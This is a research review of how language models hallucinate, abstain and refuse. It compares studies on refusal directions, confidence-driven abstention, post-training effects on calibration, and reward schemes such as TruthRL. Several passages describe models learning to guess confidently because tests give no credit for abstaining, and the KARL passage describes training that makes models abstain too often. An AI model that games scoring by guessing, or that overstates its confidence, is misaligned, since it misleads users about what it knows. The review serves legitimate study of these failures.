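Du and Hu suggest that models answer impossible questions because the signal of impossibility does not feed into the mechanism for refusing harmful requests. The directions for impossibility and refusal were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine of 0.087. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) found nearly the opposite. They compared harmful requests with questions that a model could not answer, many of them about things that do not exist, and the two refusal directions had cosines of 0.70 to 0.79.

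Part of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of prompts. Son and colleagues kept only requests that all six of their models correctly refused, so their models were already acting on the signal. Du and Hu's models almost never used ordinary refusal language for impossible tasks. Du and Hu also removed variation shared by the possible tasks before comparing directions, and without this step their average cosine was 0.240.

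Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, used pairs of questions that differed only in the part that called for abstention. In Qwen3-4B, the directions for ambiguous questions, missing knowledge and harmful requests had cosine similarities of only 0.09 to 0.19 with one another, but these directions could still affect the same decisions. When asked who played an invented film character, the unmodified model expressed doubt. After the researchers subtracted the direction for harmful requests, it named a fictitious actress.

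A model may therefore have several signals that lead it to abstain partly through the same mechanism. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) supports this, since signals of unanswerability transferred well between datasets whose questions were unanswerable for the same kind of reason. A model could reliably abstain when asked about a fictitious person and still treat an undefined cotangent as if it had a value.

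These studies also complicate the claim that abstention comes too late. The directions that Son and colleagues compared were most alike between a quarter and half of the way through the models, and Itai and colleagues had the most success steering middle layers. But Nguyen and colleagues measured how directly each component raises the scores of particular output words. An early layer could settle that a model will decline before later layers raise the score for "Sorry", so the late drop in the margin may come after the model has made the decision.

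### Abstaining from answerable questions

The circuit study covers failures only on unanswerable questions, so it does not explain why a model gets an answerable question wrong, such as the date of someone's birthday. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) studied abstention on answerable questions. They gave models 1,000 factual questions with four options and recorded the models' confidence, then asked the same questions again with an option to abstain.

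GPT-4o's earlier confidence predicted its abstention much better than the difficulty of the question did. The relationship was roughly

$$p(\text{abstain}) = \sigma\left(\frac{T - C}{\tau}\right)$$

where $C$ is confidence, $T$ is the level at which the model abstains half the time, $\tau$ sets how gradual the change is, and $\sigma$ is again an S-shaped curve. For GPT-4o, $T$ was about 77% and $\tau$ about 20 percentage points, so it would abstain about 73% of the time at a confidence of 57%, and 27% of the time at 97%.

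This caution reduced wrong answers from 36.3% of all questions to 13.4%, but it also reduced correct answers from 63.7% to 30.0%. The instructions encouraged abstention by warning that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one.

Kumaran and colleagues then steered Gemma 3 27B along a direction that separated high-confidence from low-confidence questions. Averaged over a range of layers, the model abstained 66.5% of the time when pushed hardest towards low confidence and 7.0% of the time when pushed hardest towards high confidence. The added vectors were at most about 6% as long as the residual stream vectors, so the steering was much weaker than the kind Che and Li criticised.

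However, the researchers defined high confidence by how far the best answer's probability exceeded that of the abstention option. This measure is close to the commit-abstain margin, so the steering may have partly acted directly on the preference for abstaining. The GPT-4o evidence does not have this problem, because the researchers measured the model's confidence before offering the option to abstain.

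Confidence can therefore help prevent wrong answers to questions that have an answer, at least when the model is invited to abstain. But Gemma's activations distinguished right from wrong answers only weakly (AUROC 0.59), and Kumaran and colleagues found no further information about correctness that helped predict abstention. A model confident in a false association would usually still answer.

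## What post-training changes

The experiments on abstention mostly used post-trained assistants, so they cannot show which behaviors came from pretraining and which came later. Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that a model starts out hallucinating all the time and that companies then train the rate down. Several researchers have compared base models with the assistants built from them, and their results suggest that he is roughly right about abstention but wrong about accuracy.

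### Accuracy before and after

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested six pairs of models on MMLU, a set of four-option questions from 57 subjects. They also measured calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence in an option and how often that option was right. Each assistant saw the questions as plain text, like the base model, and again in the chat format that separates a user's messages from the model's replies. These are the averages over the six pairs:

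| | Correct answers | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 68.1% | 6.2 points |
| Assistant, plain text | 71.8% | 19.3 points |
| Assistant, chat format | 72.9% | 22.0 points |

Random guessing would give 25%, so the base models already had most of the assistants' accuracy. Post-training raised accuracy slightly but made the models' confidence much less predictive of whether an answer was right.

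Multiple-choice questions are easier than recall because they display the right answer. In *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall*, Khalil and Mourad (2026) asked four pairs of models for the areas of 100 lakes and other places. They sampled 8 to 12 answers to each wording of a question, took the most frequent one, and counted it as correct if it was within 5% of the true area. They also recorded how often the right answer appeared at least once.

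| | Base: correct | Assistant: correct | Base: right at least once | Assistant: right at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 72% | 37% | 84% | 47% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 88% | 59% | 95% | 69% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 72% | 64% | 82% | 77% |
| Mistral Nemo | 71% | 63% | 90% | 87% |

Khalil and Mourad chose each model's best wording using the same questions they reported scores on, so all the scores are slightly too high. The base model still scored higher in every comparison. The Gemma 3 27B assistant did no better with the base model's prompt (58%), so the chat format did not cause its lower score. The same assistant did slightly better than its base model on MMLU, which suggests that post-training can make a fact harder to produce while leaving the model able to recognise it. The loss was much smaller in Gemma 2 27B, which is the same size, so the size of the loss must depend on how developers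 carry out the training.

Khalil and Mourad conclude that the Gemma 3 assistant forgot facts. But with so few samples, a forgotten fact looks the same as one the model has become very unlikely to produce.

*Beyond Reasoning* (Yang, Zang and colleagues, 2026) found that many facts missing from models' answers are merely improbable outputs. The researchers trained three assistants of 7 or 8 billion parameters with reinforcement learning, in which a model produces several answers to a question and training makes the rewarded ones more probable. They rewarded only correct answers and had the models answer without reasoning first. They also removed test questions whose facts appeared in training. Even so, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of questions from Google searches, rose from 30% to 46%. Across models and datasets, accuracy rose by about 27% in relative terms.

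Most of the gain came from facts the models already contained. Before training, the researchers sampled 128 answers to every test question. Among questions the model got wrong, training fixed about 84% of those where the right answer appeared at least 65 times, 52% of those where it appeared 9 to 16 times, and between 6% and 13% of those where it never appeared. Training did not meaningfully improve results on SimpleQA, whose questions the models could almost never answer.

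The internal evidence also suggests that assistants inherit their knowledge from their base models. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) patched activations from true statements into false ones, such as "The city of Seattle is in France", and recorded where this changed whether the model labelled the statement true or false. These locations were almost identical in Llama-3.1-8B and its assistant version, with correlations of at least 0.98 on all seven datasets. A truth probe trained on the base model's activations for statements about other subjects classified statements about cities in the assistant with 95.9% accuracy, slightly better than a probe trained on the assistant's activations.

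Refusal of harmful requests changed far more, from 21% in the base model to 98% in the assistant. Adding the assistant's refusal direction made the assistant refuse every harmless request in the test, while adding the base model's direction made it refuse only 8% of them. This is only indirect evidence about hallucination, because declining a harmful request is different from admitting ignorance.

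### Stages that raise and lower abstention

A base model can abstain if the prompt shows it how. Khalil and Mourad developed their method for a competition in which nearly 20% of the questions, such as which city a living person died in, had no answer. Their prompts included examples answered with "none", and their program returned nothing if no answer recurred often enough across samples. With the Gemma 3 27B base model, the program returned nothing for 89% of the unanswerable questions, and 72% of its empty answers were correct. Some of this abstention came from the program's voting rule. Still, the system scored higher overall in the competition than one built on the assistant (0.684 versus 0.568).

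Ordinary users do not supply worked examples of abstention, so an assistant needs to abstain without them. Kirichenko and colleagues measured abstention in Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released a version after each stage of post-training. The first stage was supervised fine-tuning on example replies, and the second was preference tuning, which makes the replies that people or models prefer more probable. Both stages generally increased abstention on unanswerable questions. Abstention fell after the third stage, which was reinforcement learning on mathematics and on instructions whose results a program can check.

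Questions with missing details were an exception, and abstention on them dropped sharply in the first stage. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the example replies covered few such questions. If so, a model learns to abstain on the kinds of question its training examples cover.

Calibration also depends on the stage of training. Nakkiran and colleagues compared a Mistral 7B base model with a version that had only supervised fine-tuning and another that also had preference tuning. Only the preference-tuned version was badly calibrated. Their theory predicts this, because supervised fine-tuning uses the same prediction penalty as pretraining and preference tuning does not. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) adds that developers generally do not measure calibration, so they have little reason to protect it.

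The chat format makes overconfidence worse. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed assistants the same answer either as their own reply or as part of the user's message, and asked how likely it was to be right. Average confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher, depending on the confidence measure, when the answer appeared as the assistant's own.

### Fine-tuning on facts a model does not know

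Supervised fine-tuning can also introduce errors. In 2024 Gekhman and colleagues found that when models learned new facts this way, they began to get questions wrong that they had previously answered correctly. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026). They trained Qwen 2.5-1.5B on 8,000 facts it knew and 8,000 it did not, then tested it on other facts it had known beforehand. Accuracy on these peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts. When they trained it only on known facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%.

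The researchers blame interference between similar names. After learning that an invented city called Bergadena is in Greece, a model may make mistakes about Milan. When the researchers replaced the invented names with random strings such as "Loc_fcfb42", models forgot almost nothing, even after learning a million new facts.

Training only the attention layers kept accuracy on the old facts at 93%, but the model learned almost none of the new ones. This fits the evidence that MLP layers store associations. Self-distillation, which penalises the model for departing from its earlier probabilities, let it learn the new facts while losing only about 2 percentage points on the old ones.

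Training on ordinary instruction data reduced accuracy less. After training on Alpaca, a common set of example replies, the model was 2.6 points below its starting accuracy. Interference of this kind might explain part of the loss that Khalil and Mourad measured, though nobody has tested this in Gemma 3.

Another worry is that examples containing unknown facts teach a model to answer whether or not it knows the answer. The results with random strings are evidence against this being the cause of the forgetting, because models trained on those strings also learned to answer questions they had not known. But Kaplan and colleagues measured only facts that the model knew at the start, so their results do not show whether it also became more likely to invent answers to other questions.

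*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes 2024 work by Kang and colleagues on how fine-tuned models respond to questions they cannot answer. The model imitates the replies that were paired with questions it could not answer in its fine-tuning data. It will make up an answer if those replies were confident statements, and should abstain if they were "I don't know".

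### When a guess is worth making

A model can learn to guess from its rewards even if no developer intends it. Suppose a test gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong answer or "I don't know". An answer with probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ points on average, while abstaining earns nothing. Kalai and colleagues point out that abstaining is therefore never the best choice, as even a random guess at a birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average.

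They propose giving the model a confidence threshold $t$ in the instructions and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. The expected score from answering is then

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only if $p$ is greater than $t$. The table shows what this means for a model that is 60% sure of its answer.

| Threshold | Deduction for a wrong answer | Expected score from answering |
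|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.2 |
| 75% | 3 | −0.6 |
| 90% | 9 | −3.0 |

The model should answer under the first two rules and abstain under the others. (Kalai and colleagues print a deduction of 2 for the 75% threshold, but their formula gives 3.)

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". It recommends changing these tests rather than adding new ones for hallucination, since developers compete on the established scores. It also matters that the instructions state how confident a model should be before it answers. Otherwise, whether a cautious model or a bold one ranks higher can depend on a penalty for wrong answers that neither was told about.

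This argument identifies the behaviour that earns the most points, but training might not produce it.

### Rewarding abstention

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared several kinds of training on two assistants, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. One used reinforcement learning with a reward of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, including abstention. The paper's own method, also called TruthRL, uses the same rewards except that an abstention gets a reward of 0.

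They also tried two forms of supervised fine-tuning. One used the correct answer to every question. The other, R-Tuning, replaced the answer with "I don't know" wherever the model had failed all 256 attempts. The table gives averages over four sets of difficult questions, which the models answered without documents to consult. Abstentions are replies that were neither right nor wrong.

| Training | Llama: right | Llama: wrong | Llama: abstained | Qwen: right | Qwen: wrong | Qwen: abstained |
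|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% |
| Correct answers only | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% | 21.3% | 78.7% | 0% |
| R-Tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% | 9.8% | 11.3% | 78.9% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% |
| TruthRL | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% |

The right-or-wrong reward almost eliminated abstention, as Kalai and colleagues' argument predicts. It increased the number of both right and wrong answers.

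TruthRL reduced Llama's errors by more than half and its accuracy by 1.1 points. The right-or-wrong reward is a fairer baseline for the loss in accuracy, because it shows how many questions the model could have got right with the same kind of training. Against that baseline, abstention lowered accuracy by 5.7 points for Llama and 10 for Qwen. The tradeoff is still good for most purposes, since errors were 43 and 58 points lower. But when Llama did answer, it was wrong 40% of the time.

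The right-or-wrong results also give reason to doubt the size of the gain that Yang and colleagues reported. In their study, the Llama model rose from 30% to 46% on Natural Questions, while in Wei and colleagues' tests the same model rose from 43.9% to 47.4%. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different prompts and may have used different questions. But a better prompt might achieve much of the gain that Yang and colleagues got from training.

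TruthRL samples a group of replies to the same question and makes those with above-average rewards more probable. Suppose a group of ten has six wrong answers, two right ones and two abstentions. The average reward is −0.4, so an abstention, at 0, is above average. If six answers are right and two wrong, the average is +0.4 and abstentions become less probable. Abstentions therefore become more probable whenever wrong answers outnumber right ones. This amounts to a threshold of 50%, which is also what Kalai and colleagues' formula gives for a deduction of 1.

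*KARL* (2026) reports that, early on, such training can make a model abstain too often. When the model knows little about a subject, many groups contain only wrong answers and abstentions, so training reinforces abstention in all of them. Once every reply in a group is an abstention, all the replies earn the same reward and the model learns nothing from them. Wei and colleagues' models avoided excessive abstention, and *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards for "I don't know" reduced errors without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models.

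Another approach rewards a model for stating its confidence accurately. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) describes work by Damani and colleagues that combines a reward for correctness with a penalty for misstated confidence. In its simplest form, the reward is

$$y - (y - c)^2$$

where $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $c$ is the stated confidence. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward works out as $p^2 - (c-p)^2$. The model therefore does best by giving its most probable answer and stating its true chance of being right.

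According to the paper, correctness must carry more weight than confidence. If it carried only half as much, an honest answer with a 30% chance of being right would score −0.06 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0% would score 0. Unlike abstention, this kind of training need not sacrifice correct answers if the weights are suitable, but it protects users only if they take the stated confidence into account.

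### Checking an answer by reasoning

Many assistants now write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives them a chance to catch mistakes. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (Atmakuru and Goyal, 2026) gives an example in which a model miscounts the letter r in "raspberry", rereads the word and corrects itself. Rereading provides real evidence because the word is in the prompt. When the needed fact is not in the prompt, the model can only draw on its weights again, and it may well repeat the error if they contain a strong false association.

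The evidence fits this difference. In tests by Kelly and colleagues, longer reasoning made Gemini 4 Carbon much more reliable on mathematical and rule-following tasks. Yang and colleagues found that asking models to reason step by step helped factual recall inconsistently, and less than reinforcement learning did.

Reasoning does not necessarily help a model abstain either. Kirichenko and colleagues raised the reasoning limit of s1.1, an open model with 32 billion parameters, from 512 to 4,096 tokens. Its accuracy on answerable mathematics problems rose, but it abstained no more often on unanswerable ones, and on one set it abstained less. The reasoning often included doubts that were missing from the final answer, as in Li and Gu's payphone problem.

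*Do I Really Know?* (2026) reports that teaching models to verify their answers reduced errors while preserving more correct answers than a method that relied heavily on refusal.

Reasoning can also become a source of errors during training. Atmakuru and Goyal trained six open models to answer factual questions, rewarding only the final answer. Between 27% and 55% of the sentences in the models' reasoning contained a false statement. When the final answer was right, the reward made the entire text more probable, including any false statements.

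To see whether models learned these falsehoods, the researchers turned each one into a multiple-choice question and tested versions of the model saved during training. After a model earned a reward for reasoning that contained a false statement, it chose that statement 4.83 percentage points more often on average. For false statements from questions outside the training set, the increase was 0.17 points. Models were also 7.23% less likely to abstain when asked about falsehoods that had been rewarded.

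When a model made a false statement, such as that Mount Everest is in Arizona, then corrected itself and went on to answer properly, the training strengthened the false statement about as much as if the model had never corrected it.

The effect is small, and a model that chooses a falsehood from a list might not generate it unprompted. However, the model was also more likely to generate the false statements after training. Rewarding only the final answer therefore seems to improve a model's answers while making its underlying knowledge slightly less accurate.

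### Checking an answer against documents

Documents and search results give a model evidence from outside its weights, so they can correct a false association that the model would only repeat if it reasoned for longer. Wei and colleagues tested this by giving their models retrieved documents with the same four sets of questions. Without further training, Qwen's right answers rose from 22.7% to 38.6%, and its wrong answers fell from 61.4% to 46.5%.

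Llama's right answers rose too, from 32.1% to 37.7%, but its wrong answers rose slightly, from 53.1% to 54.1%. Its abstentions fell from 14.8% to 8.2%. On MuSiQue, where a question requires several facts, its errors rose from 64.7% to 73.0%. Having documents in the prompt seems to have made Llama more likely to answer even when they did not contain enough information.

Combining documents with TruthRL worked much better: Llama answered 44.4% of questions correctly and 18.8% incorrectly. The documents supplied missing facts, and the training discouraged guesses when facts were still missing. Search alone does not remove the incentive to guess because, as Kalai and colleagues note, a right-or-wrong test still rewards a guess whenever the search finds nothing useful.

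These are small models from 2024 that received a fixed set of documents. A current assistant can search again if the first results are poor, which should increase the benefit, though it can also find pages with false information.

### Whether models have the function of being accurate

Millikan holds that a thing's function depends on its history, and reinforcement learning for correct answers gives a model the right kind of history. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, a correct answer that the model had given only occasionally became its usual answer because it was correct. Giving correct answers is therefore a plausible function of the trained model, though not of a base model.

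The truth of the answers helps explain why training preserved the tendency to give them, even though the reward depended on a grader and not directly on the facts. The grader in that experiment was another language model, which agreed with people on 92% of answers and accepted answers mostly because they were true. This explanation would be weaker if the grader had accepted confident or flattering answers regardless of truth.

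Selection can also preserve behavior that did not contribute to the reward. In Atmakuru and Goyal's experiment, training made the false statements more likely only because they accompanied correct answers, much as a useless gene can spread because it sits next to a useful one. Producing those statements is therefore not one of the model's functions.

Kalai and colleagues describe language models as optimised to be good test-takers, which suggests that their function is to score well on tests. If training never rewarded a model for abstaining, a wrong guess is a failed attempt at a correct answer, but not a malfunction. Wei and colleagues used TruthRL to train a Llama model that was also rewarded for declining to answer when it was likely to be wrong. If that model confidently gives a birthday it has no information about, it has failed to do something that training selected it to do.

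Scott Logic's claim that developers do not train models to be truthful is therefore wrong for models trained in these ways. How far the claim applies to a particular commercial assistant depends on what its developer rewarded.
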